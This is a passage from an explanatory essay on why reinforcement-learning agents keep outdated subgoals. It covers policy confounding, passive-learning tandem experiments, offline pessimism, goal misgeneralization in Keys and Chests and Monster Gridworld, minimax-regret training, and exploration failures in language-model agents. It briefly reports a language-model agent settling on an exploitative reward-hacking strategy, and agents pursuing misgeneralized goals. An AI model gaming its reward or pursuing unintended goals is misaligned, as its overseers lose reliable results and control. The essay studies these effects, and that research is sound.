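In Key2Door, however, added randomness did not help. A likely reason is that random moves seldom take the agent to the door without the key when it starts beside the key. Reaching the door without the key would be informative, but it requires a large departure from the usual path, and noise around a policy produces small ones. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) gives figures for a slightly different version of the task, in which the agent can see whether it has the key. Even an agent that moves entirely at random has the key 83% of the time when it is next to the door. One that takes the best action 90% of the time has it in 99.9% of cases.

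Suau and colleagues designed their tiny mazes to expose the effect, so the results don't show how common it is in realistic tasks. They do cite earlier reports of agents that chose actions based on a game's timer or background clouds. They also describe an imaginary office robot that normally reaches the coffee machine by a corridor and enters the printer room only to make copies. When someone blocks the corridor, the robot goes for coffee through the printer room and comes back with a photocopy. It has only learned to make copies when it is in the printer room, and has not developed a desire for photocopies that overrides its instructions.

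### How the advantage function changes the balance

Suau's later paper finds that policy confounding depends partly on a detail of how designers compute updates. Policy-gradient methods can weight each action by its value Q(s,a), or by its advantage, which is Q(s,a) minus the average value V(s) of the situation. Designers usually choose the advantage because it makes updates less noisy. Suau proves that it also changes how much rare and common experiences count:

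A = (1 − P)(Q − Q′)

Here P is the proportion of this state-action pair among the pairs that the network treats as the same situation, and Q′ is the average value of the other pairs. As an experience becomes more common, P approaches 1 and the experience's advantage shrinks towards 0.

Suppose a network's value estimates have begun to depend only on the agent's location, not on whether it has the key. Next to the door, moving right is worth 1 with the key and 0 without it.

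| Probability of taking the best action | Advantage of moving right with the key | Advantage of moving right without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.305 | −0.695 |
| 0.7 | 0.040 | −0.960 |
| 0.9 | 0.006 | −0.994 |

An agent that learns from Q-values reinforces "move right here" at full strength every time the door opens. An agent that learns from advantages hardly reinforces that move once success is routine, and it weights a single failure without the key more than 150 times as heavily as a success with the key.

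In all three tasks, PPO agents trained on advantages did well in both the training and test versions, while agents trained on Q-values did poorly in the test versions. PPO normally uses advantages, yet it failed in the earlier experiments. Suau attributes this to normalisation. Most implementations rescale the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. If a batch contained only steps next to the door with the key, taken by an agent that moves right 90% of the time, normalisation would turn the advantage of 0.006 into about 0.33, and the routine success would again produce a sizeable update. When Suau switched normalisation on, performance in the Key2Door test fell, as this explanation predicts.

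Larger batches, which are more likely to include a rare failure, helped agents trained on Q-values in two of the tasks but had little effect in the Frozen T-Maze. Suau says that advantages reduce the problem but don't guarantee that a network learns what determines its reward. They also can't help with an experience that never occurs. For example, an agent that always has the key when it is near the door has no failures to weight.

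### The tandem experiments

A 2021 experiment with Atari games showed that an agent usually doesn't learn well from the complete experience of a successful agent, even though one might expect such varied data to protect its network.

Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) based their experiment in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* on a 1963 study by the psychologists Held and Hein. Held and Hein coupled two young animals so that both saw the same scenes but only one controlled the movement, and only that one developed normal vision. Ostrovski and colleagues paired two DQN agents in the same way. The active agent played the game and learned as usual. The passive agent had the same architecture and learned from the same batches in the same order, but never chose the actions that generated the data. The only other difference between the agents was their random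 initial weights.

Across 57 games, the passive agents generally did much worse than the active ones. The active and passive networks' values were similar for the actions the active agent usually took, but less similar for other actions. After 100 million steps, the highest-valued action differed between the two networks in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. In about 12 of the games, the passive network greatly overestimated some values, and the overestimates grew as training continued.

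Bootstrapping can spread one wrong value estimate to others. To test whether it causes the errors, Ostrovski and colleagues computed the passive agent's targets from the active agent's network, so that both agents learned from the same targets as well as the same data. This eliminated the overestimation but narrowed the performance gap only slightly, so bootstrapping makes the errors larger without causing them.

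The passive agent's worse performance seems to come instead from how its network generalises to actions that are rare in the data. When the active agent explored more, the passive agent came closer to matching it. Making the game randomly repeat some actions, which introduced no new ones, made no substantial difference. Extra updates on the same data made the passive agent worse, so it wasn't merely undertrained. In a small control task, the gap between the agents was smaller with wider networks and larger with deeper ones. When the passive agent used the active agent's internal features and trained only its own final layer, it performed about as well as the active agent.

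A second version of the experiment is closer to agent A's situation. Ostrovski and colleagues trained an agent normally, froze its policy and used it to generate data. A copy with the same weights then continued to train on those data. The copy began as a good player and learned only about what it was already doing, yet its performance fell quickly in all but the easiest games. The result was just as bad when the copy used SARSA, which does not take a maximum over estimated values. Fitting full returns without bootstrapping did not prevent the problem either. The copy accurately predicted the value of the usual actions, but its estimates for unusual ones went wrong, and some rose high enough to change which actions it chose.

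An agent that acts on its own value estimates soon corrects an overestimate by trying the action. Ostrovski and colleagues took a passive agent, which learns from another agent's data, and mixed in data it had generated itself. When this made up 10–20% of the data, the performance gap between the two agents shrank substantially, and at 50% it closed.

Later work largely confirms the effect, though the amount of self-generated data an agent needs varies. In *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration*, Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) had two agents share one buffer, with one generating 90% of the data and the other 10%. Over 55 Atari games, the 10% agent still did significantly worse. Both agents learned from the same data, so they had the same coverage, but the data matched their own policies to different degrees. Lin and colleagues argue that this match has to be kept separate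 from coverage. A larger buffer helped in some simulated robot tasks but left most of the gap in the Atari games they tried.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL*, repeated the comparison on 31 tasks with DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains its policy inside the model. Passive agents again did worse in many tasks. Their policies exploited errors in the model, and the agents ended up in states the data didn't contain, where they often got stuck. Training only on data from successful play made this worse, because those data cover only a few ways of doing the task, while adding exploratory data helped. Letting the passive agent collect 10% of its training data itself restored its performance to the active agent's level. About 6% was enough when the agent collected data only after its model had begun to fail on the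 agent's own trajectories.

The network's internal features may also change. *An Empirical Study of Implicit Regularization in Deep Offline RL* (2022) found that a passive agent's features collapse to a lower rank than the active agent's, so the network distinguishes fewer independent aspects of the situation. This would make the network more likely to confuse a rare action with a common one, although the finding doesn't establish which problem comes first.

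### Estimates that drift

In a neural network, training only on key trips can change agent A's estimate for the direct route, and nothing in the data determines whether it goes up or down. Underrating an action the agent already avoids doesn't change how it plays, so the errors that affect game scores are mostly upward ones, which change the agent's behavior once they raise an action's estimate above the current highest.

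Drift can occasionally help. If training happened to push the estimate for the direct route above 6.56 while agent A was still acting and learning, A would walk to the open door, get 9 and keep going there. This is the same kind of accident as policy churn. If A were learning only from logs, drift could send it to the door whether or not the door was locked, and A would learn nothing from the result.

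Drift also weakens the link between an estimate and the agent's history. A tabular agent's 0 for the direct route comes from its direct trips, but a network's low value might come from those trips, from generalisation about similar-looking routes, or from thousands of later updates on key trips. The network's low value therefore doesn't show that the agent ever found the door locked.

Self-generated data work well in the tandem experiments because the errors there are mainly overestimates. Agent A also generates all its own data, but its underestimate remains uncorrected. To correct both kinds of error, an agent needs some experience of following its own policy and some experience of the actions it avoids under that policy.

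### Pessimism in offline learning

Often an agent can't collect its own data, for example because trial and error on patients or expensive robots would be too dangerous. Offline reinforcement learning instead trains a policy entirely from a fixed dataset. The agent then can't test its overestimates by trying the actions, and if it picks the action with the highest estimate, that estimate will tend to be too high. Designers therefore make the learner pessimistic about actions the data cover poorly. Some methods subtract a penalty from the estimated values of these actions. Others exclude rare actions or keep the policy close to the one that collected the data.

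A simple version subtracts β/√n from an action's estimated value, where n is the number of times the action appears in the data and β is a constant. Exploration bonuses of the kind described earlier add a similar quantity, so uncertainty about an action makes an exploring agent more likely to choose it and a pessimistic agent less likely to. Suppose β is 10 and the logs contain 10,000 key trips and four direct trips to the open door. The key route scores 6.56 − 0.1 = 6.46. The direct route scores 9 − 5 = 4, so the agent fetches the key even though every direct trip in its data returned 9. It would need 16 such trips in its data to prefer the direct route.

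This agent's score for the direct route is low because the designer asked for a cautious lower bound, not because the agent misread its evidence or has a special liking for keys. As *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) explains, an algorithm with no protection against overestimation typically needs data that cover every policy it might consider. With pessimism, the weaker condition of single-policy coverage is enough to guarantee that the learner does at least as well as any policy the data cover well. Pessimism therefore protects agents from bad surprises, but it may also lead them to pass up good options that are rare in the data.

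### Competence without a meaningful reward

Pessimism can determine an agent's behaviour so thoroughly that the reward hardly matters. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained about 16,000 offline agents, many of them on datasets where they had replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the true rewards negated. In many tasks, these agents still performed well. Some did better than the policy that had collected the data, and a few did better than agents trained on the true reward.

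One example is a small grid with a key and some lava. The true reward is +1 for reaching the key and −1 for touching the lava. The recorded episodes are mostly poor, but recording stopped early whenever the agent touched lava, while an agent that reached the key could stay there indefinitely. A pessimistic learner was trained with three different wrong rewards and went to the key every time, even when the reward punished it for doing so. An agent that imitated the recorded actions failed.

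The pessimistic learner starts by assigning the lowest possible value to anything the data don't show, including what follows an episode that stops early. Episodes that continue to the end avoid this penalty, and the longest episodes in these data are the ones that reach the key. The learner favors actions that keep it within the data, and those actions happen to lead to the key. Li and colleagues call this tendency a survival instinct, although it results from the penalties and requires no wish to survive.

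The same thing can happen in the key-and-door example. Suppose the logs contain 1,000 key trips and no direct trips. The learner subtracts 10/√n from the estimated value of each route with n logged trips and gives any route with no logged trips a value of −10.

| Rewards in the logs | Key route | Direct route |
|---|---|---|
| True | 6.24 | −10 |
| All zero | −0.32 | −10 |
| Multiplied by −1 | −6.88 | −10 |

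The agent fetches the key in every case. If 50 of the 1,000 trips had instead gone directly to a locked door, the agent trained on zeros would still fetch the key, with scores of −0.32 and −1.41, but the agent trained on negated rewards would switch to the direct route. The reward has more influence on the choice once the data contain more than one familiar option.

Li and colleagues found this pattern in their larger experiments. Wrong rewards did little harm on several datasets from simulated walking and hopping robots, where recording stopped when the robot fell, so longer episodes were usually better. They also did little harm on much of the data from expert policies, since an agent that stays close to expert behaviour will perform well. When the data came from many different policies, agents trained on wrong rewards generally did worse than those trained on the true reward. In a running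 task where every episode lasted 1,000 steps, episode length did not indicate quality, and agents trained on wrong rewards mostly did no better than imitation.

Two algorithms with mathematical guarantees of pessimism were the most robust, while CQL, a popular method, almost always failed on one robot's data when the rewards were wrong. Li and colleagues prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will mostly stay within the data. Whether it also performs well depends on whether the behaviours that keep it there are good. If the data favour bad behaviour, the learner may perform badly even with the correct reward.

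*Flexible Blood Glucose Control* (2025) reports a similar result for an offline agent that learns from patients' preferences how to control blood sugar. The experimenters reversed the preference labels on a growing share of the data to imitate patients' mistakes. Performance fell significantly only when all the labels were wrong. The paper suggests pessimism as a possible explanation and considers the result good for safety, because an agent that ignores mistaken labels is less likely to harm a patient. But the same mechanism could also lead an agent to ignore correct labels.

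An agent can therefore behave steadily and competently even when the training reward favours nothing. With a reward of 0 everywhere, the correct value of every route is 0, and an agent with correct estimates would have no reason to prefer any of them. The zero-reward agent still crosses the grid, avoids the lava and stops at the key, so an onlooker would naturally say that it wanted the key. It goes there because of the penalties and because of which episodes someone happened to record in full. Agent A's mistake about the door can't explain this behaviour, and neither can a reward for the key like agent B's.

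Li and colleagues recommend that researchers who evaluate offline algorithms also train them on wrong rewards, to see how much of the performance comes from the reward. Anyone with an agent's training data could use the same control to study a subgoal. If an agent retrained on the same logs with every reward set to zero still fetched the key, then the original agent's fetching the key would be poor evidence that its reward had taught it to value the key or the door.

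## Subgoals that persist when the agent no longer learns

Developers usually freeze an agent's policy before they deploy it. The agent still acts and may still collect rewards, but the outcomes no longer change its parameters or its value estimates. Suppose agent A's designer froze it when its estimates were 6.56 for the key route and 0 for the direct route. If someone then sent it through the open door a hundred times, it would collect 9 each time but still fetch the key in the next episode. If it were still learning, 13 such trips would change its choice.

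A frozen agent doesn't react when its usual route gets worse either. The earlier agent could return to the direct route after someone moved the key farther away only because it was still learning. A frozen copy would keep fetching the key even if the key route gave no reward. Any frozen agent that can't observe its past failures will ignore them, whatever its designer trained it to do, so this persistence wouldn't show that the agent is devoted to keys.

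Once frozen, agents A and B therefore both keep fetching the key forever. Occasional random actions don't change this. The hypothetical coding agent described earlier, which skipped an unnecessary check once in a thousand answers, would keep skipping it at that rate. It would gain an average of 0.1 from each skip, but would not become more likely to skip the check again.

A frozen policy can still adapt within an episode if its input includes what has happened so far. Suppose agent A could walk to the door, find it locked and go back for the key, reaching the reward after nine steps, for a value of 10 × 0.9⁸, or about 4.30. Trying the door first is then worth 9 if the door is open and 4.30 if it is locked. On average, this beats the key route's 6.56 if the door is open in more than about 48% of episodes. If the door had been open that often in training, the agent could have learned to try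 it first and fetch the key only when necessary. If its designer then froze the policy and unlocked the door permanently, the agent would stop fetching the key without further learning. But agent A settled on its route while the door was always locked, so it had no reason to learn such a rule.

An agent may keep failing even when it can observe the failure, if training never taught it to respond. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, with a reward for each correct visit and a penalty for each wrong one. In training, the agent could often follow a partner that knew the order. When Shah and colleagues replaced this partner with one that used a wrong order, the agent followed it despite repeated penalties and scored far worse than it would have by moving randomly. The agent received its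 past rewards as an input, so it could have noticed the penalties and stopped following, but in training following the partner had always been right.

### Keys that open nothing

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) tested a subgoal much like agent A's in a maze game called Keys and Chests. The agent picks up a key by walking over it. If it reaches a chest while holding a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. Only opening a chest gives a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and the ratio was reversed in the test mazes.

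In the test mazes, the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could never use half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displays in a corner of the screen. Its average return was much lower than in training, but the drop doesn't measure how much reward the agent lost through detours, because the two kinds of maze may have offered different total rewards.

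Langosco and colleagues say the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests. They suggest that this goal was easier to learn because it gives more frequent signs of progress than opening chests does. Collecting keys early also lost the agent little reward in training, because there was a chest for every key and, with a discount of 0.999 per step, opening a chest 20 steps later reduced the discounted value of its reward by only about 2%.

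In Keys and Chests, the agent could not have encountered a useless key during training under any exploration schedule. Opening a chest uses up one key, so the difference between the number of chests left and the number of keys left, including those in hand, never changes during an episode. A maze that starts with five keys and ten chests always has five more chests than keys. To compare fetching another key with opening a chest when keys outnumber chests, the agent needed levels that started with more keys than chests. Agent A, by contrast, could have taken the better route in any episode.

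The agent acts as if another key were worth more than it is, so it could still be described as having an uncorrected estimate. But unlike agent A, which underestimates something it never does, this agent would be overestimating something it keeps doing. Freezing does not explain where the error came from, but it does explain why the error lasts, since every unnecessary key would have given the agent evidence against the habit if it had gone on learning in the test mazes.

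The error seems to have come from how the network generalised, applying a rule that had worked in the training mazes to mazes where that rule failed. The agent had no memory of earlier frames, but it didn't need one because the screen showed every remaining key and chest. Its attempts to reach the inventory also suggest a learned response to anything that looks like a key, since walking towards those icons had never earned it any reward.

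### Shields without monsters

Shah and colleagues created a similar situation by changing only the length of training episodes. In their Monster Gridworld, an agent moves around a 14 × 14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. Picking up an apple gives +1, picking up a shield gives no reward, and colliding with a monster gives −1 unless the agent has a shield. If it has one, the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The best strategy is to collect mainly shields while monsters remain and mainly apples afterwards.

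They trained separate agents on episodes of 25, 100 and 200 steps, then tested them all on 200-step episodes. For each length they trained ten agents, discarded the best and the worst, and ran the other eight for 100 episodes each. The agents trained on 25 steps collected more shields and fewer apples than those trained on 200. The agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. Once the monsters were gone, both groups picked up shields about as often as an agent that moved at random.

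Monsters are almost always present during the first 25 steps, so the agents with short episodes rarely had to choose between a shield and an apple on a board without monsters. That situation came up in the same game soon after their episodes ended. More random moves within those 25 steps would seldom have produced it, but longer episodes routinely did.

Here too, generalisation explains more of the behaviour than an estimate left over from earlier experience does. The agents with short episodes had hardly any results from boards without monsters, so they partly extended what they had learned on boards with monsters. They still collected some apples, so their behaviour fell between the intended strategy and always preferring shields. Shah and colleagues would say that such an agent pursues the wrong goal, but by their definition this means only that its behaviour fits that goal. The agent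 need not want shields or represent a goal inside its network.

### Training on the levels where the agent loses most

Longer episodes helped because they happened to include the missing comparison. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies training methods that search for such comparisons automatically. A policy's regret in a level is the best return any policy could get there minus the return this policy gets. Ordinary training maximises the average return over a fixed mix of levels. In minimax-regret training, an adversary picks the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimise that regret.

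Suppose a version of agent A can see whether the door is locked, and the door is open in 1% of training episodes. Always fetching the key loses 2.44 in those episodes, but about 0.024 per episode when averaged over all episodes. If training stops when the agent's average return is within 0.024 of the best possible, the agent may still always fetch the key. An adversary that selects episodes with high regret would choose open-door episodes however rare they were in the original mix, and would keep choosing them until the agent stopped fetching the key in them.

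Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of both points. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only a share α of the training levels penalises some substitute goal, such as collecting keys. A policy that pursues the substitute on every level then loses at most α on average, so ordinary training that accepts any policy within α of the best average can end with that policy. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the minimum is also within ε of the best return on any mix of levels, including the mix it meets after deployment. The proof assumes that the agent can see which level it is in, which makes zero regret on every level possible in principle.

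The real agent A can't see the lock, so it can't have zero regret both when the door is locked and when it is open. Going straight to a locked door loses 6.56, and fetching a key for an open door loses 2.44. The policy with the smallest worst-case loss goes straight to the door in about 27% of episodes and loses 1.78 on average, whether the door is locked or open. A weaker version of the theorem covers such agents by allowing for this unavoidable loss.

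To test the methods, Abdel Sadek and colleagues rebuilt Keys and Chests on a smaller grid. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. With ordinary training, agents collected too many keys unless the second kind made up about 10% of training levels. In CoinRun, another game from the 2022 experiments, agents had learned to run to the right-hand end of the level, where the coin always was. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced this problem.

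When 1% of levels had surplus keys, an agent in the rebuilt Keys and Chests would have trained on about 31,000 such levels over 400 million steps. It still collected the extra keys, despite plenty of evidence that they were useless. Untried actions can't easily explain this. More probably, updates from the other 99% of levels, which favoured picking up keys, also affected its behaviour in the rare levels, because the network uses the same parameters on all of them.

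The minimax-regret methods keep a store of levels with high estimated regret and train on them repeatedly. ACCEL, the most flexible of them, also creates new levels by making small changes to stored ones. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues calculated each level's best possible return exactly, ACCEL produced agents that behaved as intended even with surplus keys in only one training level in 100,000. In Keys and Chests, this calculation meant comparing 21,600 possible orders of collection for every level.

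Designers usually can't calculate the best possible return, so a practical version uses the highest return the agent has achieved on the level. With this substitute, ACCEL did worse than ordinary training in Keys and Chests. When a maze has only three chests, the agent is unlikely to get a high return by chance. The highest recorded return therefore stays low, the estimated regret is small, and the adversary neglects the levels the agent most needs. The training method then has the same problem as agent A, because it underestimates the return possible in a level and the agent makes no attempt that would correct the estimate.

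The adversary also has to look for high regret, not just low returns. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had it choose the levels where the agent scored lowest, it filled most of its store with unsolvable mazes. An adversary also cannot choose a level it cannot produce. Without surplus-key levels in the original mix, ACCEL could prevent the problem only if its changes could turn ordinary levels into surplus-key ones.

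Another of their tasks gives more direct evidence that generalisation matters. A mouse gets a reward for reaching some cheese, which lies on a dish in most training levels. The mouse's input showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once. Ordinary training produced mice that went to the dish, unless the cheese and the dish were apart in about 1% of training levels. When the input showed the dish only once, ordinary training worked somewhat better, even when such levels were rarer. The levels and rewards were the same in both cases, so a lack of data can't explain the difference.

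Longer training also helped somewhat. When the cheese and the dish were apart in 0.1% of levels, ordinary training gradually overcame the habit after 200 million steps. When they were apart in a smaller share of levels, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training didn't match what most of the minimax-regret methods had achieved in 200 million.

### A language model and a useless key

A language model may have to move through a maze unlike any it trained on. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model, on small grids written as text. The model saw the whole grid and chose one move at a time. The researchers instructed it to reach the goal in as few steps as possible and explained that a key opens a locked door.

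| Grid | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| A locked door blocks the way | 100% | 100% |
| A key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two shortest paths, with a key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |
| The same two paths without a key | 75.5% | |

In the grid with no door, the model did not pick up the key in 83% of runs. It had never tried skipping the key there, but the layout it observed showed that nothing blocked its path. Agent A has no such information about the lock. The key still had some influence, because 75% of the moves that departed from a shortest route went towards it.

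The result for the two paths is weaker evidence of an attraction to keys. Taking the path with the key had no downside, so even a slight preference could have decided the choice. The 67.3% also has no baseline from the grid without a key, where the model may already have favoured the same path. With about 100 runs of each kind, the difference between success rates of 71.4% and 75.5% could easily be due to chance.

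Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that the instructions didn't fully override this. If so, the comparison was missing from the model's training text, where a key is presumably seldom useless. The instructions may also have contributed, since they included directions for picking up keys and opening doors even when the grid had no door. Either way, an outdated estimate can't be the cause, because the model had no earlier trips through these grids to learn from.

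Shah and colleagues had produced a similar habit in Gopher, an older language model with 280 billion parameters, using only a prompt. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model asked the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluated an expression. Gopher then correctly handled expressions with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked what 6 was. Every example in the prompt had required at least one question.

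### Revision within the context window

A language model's context window holds the text it can use at one time, including its instructions and the results of its earlier actions. New text in the window can change what the model does next even though its parameters stay fixed. If the window showed that a direct trip had returned 9 and a key trip 6.56, a frozen model could take the direct route on later trips. It could also act on a note that someone had unlocked the door, while the same note would have no effect on agent A. But the change lasts only while that text stays in the window, so the model starts the next session with its old habit unless someone saves the text and supplies it again.

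The record also has to include evidence about the neglected action. If the model always repeats whatever has worked best so far, it can get stuck within a single session, as agent A does over a whole training run. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) tested Google's Gemma 2 models on bandit problems with 50 pulls each and a running record of the results. When the models could reason in writing before each choice, the smallest tried an average of 40% of the arms in ten-arm problems, and the two larger ones tried 65%. Without that reasoning, all three tried about 25%. The models mostly stopped trying new arms after about ten pulls, and with 20 arms the larger ones tried only 45%.

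A second reason for persistence appeared in the same experiments. When one action appeared many times in the record, the smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose it again 96% of the time, even if it had earned little reward. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14% of the time and usually chose the action with the best result so far. A small model with a record full of key trips might therefore fetch the key again simply because it had done so before, without having a low estimate of the direct route or valuing keys.

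Schmied and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but when it was correct, the models still picked the greedy action in 64% of cases. Reinforcement learning on these problems made the models explore more, though still less than they should. In maths training, by contrast, entropy commonly collapses. The difference may be that an early exploratory pull can raise the rewards from later pulls.

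Models also commit too early when there are only two options. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language-model agents delegated a task to one of two peers in each of 50 rounds. In most of the 30 runs, they settled on one peer within the first few rounds and stayed with it. This was often the worse peer. An upper-confidence-bound rule given the same choices tried both and then mostly used the better one.

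JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to Explore*, built tasks that reward patience. In one, the model searches a tree with hidden rewards. Some branches give high rewards at first and then barely improve, while others start low and rise steadily to the highest rewards. GPT-5's best reward was 0.58 out of a maximum of 1 with 36 queries, and 0.77 with 60. A simple program that picked its next query at random, with a preference for promising branches, reached 0.94 and 0.97. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and later models may well explore better.

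Splitting the same number of queries among several independent runs and keeping the best result improved the models' scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't help a searcher that already uses a single run optimally. Splitting probably helped the models because each new run started without the early results that had kept the previous run on a poor branch. Replacing the record with a summary at regular intervals also improved performance.

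Instructions to explore seem to have a limited effect. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes a model that settled on an exploitative strategy while training in small grid worlds. A prompt to consider unexplored areas, and to question whether the obvious move was best, delayed this but did not prevent it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of its last two made no difference.

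An agent can also explore before it has a task. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) let agents spend up to 100 steps exploring an environment, then gave their observations to a separate model that had to complete tasks there. Shallow or repetitive exploration could make the second model perform worse than it would have with no observations. If agent A's designer used this method, the exploring agent would have to walk to the door without the key at least once for its observations to be useful.

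### Agents that keep learning

A designer could instead let the agent keep learning after deployment. This would help an agent that overrates what it is doing, as long as the consequences of its mistake leave it able to learn. It would help agent A only if agent A also explored.

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that never stops learning and gets +1 for each tree it fells in a grid with up to ten trees. New trees grow faster when more are standing. By their formula, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 22% with five trees, 9% with one and one in a million with none. At first the agent was so unskilled that the grid was usually full, and felling more trees always increased its reward. As it improved, it cleared nearly all its grids and then received almost no reward for a long time.

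The agent eventually learned to leave the last few trees standing, and both the trees and its reward recovered. It was learning from 256 copies of the grid at once, so even if all of them were bare, a tree would have appeared in one of them about every 3,900 steps. When Shah and colleagues set the chance of regrowth on a bare grid to zero, the agent cut down every tree and never recovered.

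## Telling a wrong estimate from a terminal value

Agents A and B both fetch the key, A because of a wrong estimate and B because the key itself is worth 4 to it. An observer who sees only their choices can't tell which agent is which. If the agents sometimes choose at random, the obvious inference is even that A values keys more than B does.

Suppose both agents use Boltzmann exploration at a temperature of 1, with learning switched off so their estimates stay fixed. A rates the key route 6.56 above the direct route, so it goes straight to the door about once in 700 episodes. B's gap is only 1.56, so it goes straight to the door in about 17% of episodes. An observer who assumes that both agents know the door is open can calculate each agent's gap from these frequencies. Because the detour reduces the return by 2.44, the observer would conclude that the key is worth 6.56 + 2.44 = 9 to A and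 1.56 + 2.44 = 4 to B. This is right for B, but the correct figure for A is 0.

### What behaviour leaves open

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behaviour, and economists have a counterpart called dynamic discrete choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that the two fields use much the same formula for choice probabilities, the one Boltzmann exploration uses. They also share the problem that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. This matters most when predicting behaviour under new conditions. In one of the paper's examples, economists estimated the preferences of Danish car owners under a very high tax on new cars, then used them to predict the effects of lower taxes that Denmark had hardly tried. An observer who thought agent A loved keys would also predict badly under new conditions, when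 A had made a few trips through the open door.

The observer could drop the assumption that A knows about the door. Let k be what the key is worth to A, and d be A's estimate for the direct route. A's behaviour shows only that 6.56 + k − d = 6.56, so every explanation in which k equals d fits. A may care nothing for keys and think the door is locked, or value the key at 9 and know that the door is open. It may also value the key at 4 and expect the door to be open 44% of the time. With more episodes, the observer could measure the gap more precisely but still couldn't tell which of these explanations is right.

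*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers an agent's preferences, beliefs and biases together. In one example, an agent takes the long way to a vegetarian cafe. It may be avoiding a donut store that would tempt it on the shorter route, or it may have set out for a noodle shop on the route it took, without knowing the shop was closed. The program infers a strong liking for noodles if it assumes the agent firmly believed the shop was open, but if it assumes the agent didn't believe this, the walk provides no information about how much the agent likes noodles.

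Evans and colleagues asked 40 people to explain the same walk, and the three leading kinds of explanation people gave matched the program's. In another experiment, an agent ate at the donut store in two episodes out of three. The program still gave a 59% probability that the agent preferred the vegetarian cafe, and 54% of 50 people agreed, apparently because they thought the agent had given in to temptation when it passed close to the donuts. People evidently don't assume that someone's most frequent choice is what they value most. But the program's answers depend on the probability it initially assigns to each belief, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often aren't enough to identify a single set of preferences.

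*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a more general limit. It describes an agent as a reward function combined with a planner, which is any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. If nothing is known about the planner, any reward function fits any behaviour. Agent A could have a planner that fetches the key whatever the rewards are. It could also have a planner that maximises reward, with a reward function that rewards exactly the actions A takes, or a planner that minimises reward, with a reward function that penalises exactly those actions.

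Armstrong and Mindermann argue that these odd pairs, though they look contrived, are among the simplest explanations available, because each needs little more than a description of the behaviour itself. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. That length depends on the programming language, so the argument is partly informal. Watching the agent in more environments doesn't rule out these explanations either. Even an agent that gives up the key after 13 direct trips could have the goal of fetching keys until it has made 13 direct trips. This goal is implausible, but only an assumption about how the agent works rules it out.

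For agent A that assumption is easy to justify, because anyone can read its code and see that it chooses greedily and learns from returns. It is harder to justify for trained neural networks. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that we can usually guess an animal's drives, such as feeding and fleeing, and infer its beliefs from them, but that a language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) assumes that a model of the world guides an agent's behaviour, and still finds a theoretical limit on how well past behaviour can predict what the agent will do in a new environment.

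An experimenter who can change the environment learns more about what an agent values than one who only watches. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) studies an experimenter who repeatedly changes a maze and observes the agent's response. It shows that a simple procedure for choosing the next maze yields close to the most information possible from a given number of mazes. The agent in that paper behaves optimally in every maze, unlike agent A, so a tester has to change A's evidence as well as its surroundings to find out what A values.

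### Forced trials

In a forced trial, the tester makes the agent take the action it avoids, with learning switched on. Agent A gets 9 from each direct trip and changes its route after 13 of them. Agent B also gets 9, which is what it predicted, so its estimates don't change and it returns to the key as soon as the tester lets it choose.

A switch shows that the agent valued the key less than what it lost by taking the detour, but the agent may still have valued the key somewhat. An agent that shared A's mistake about the door but also got 1 from the key would rate the key route at 7.56 and switch after 18 forced trips. If the key were worth 2, it would switch after 29. It would keep taking the key route forever only if the key were worth more than 2.44.

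A failure to switch is also ambiguous, because the agent may be learning slowly. The version of agent A that averages all its past returns needs 135 direct trips before it switches, so a tester who stopped at 100 would mistake it for B. The tester also has to force the whole route, because an agent made to take only the first step towards the door might turn round and fetch the key anyway. The poor return would then seem to confirm its low estimate.

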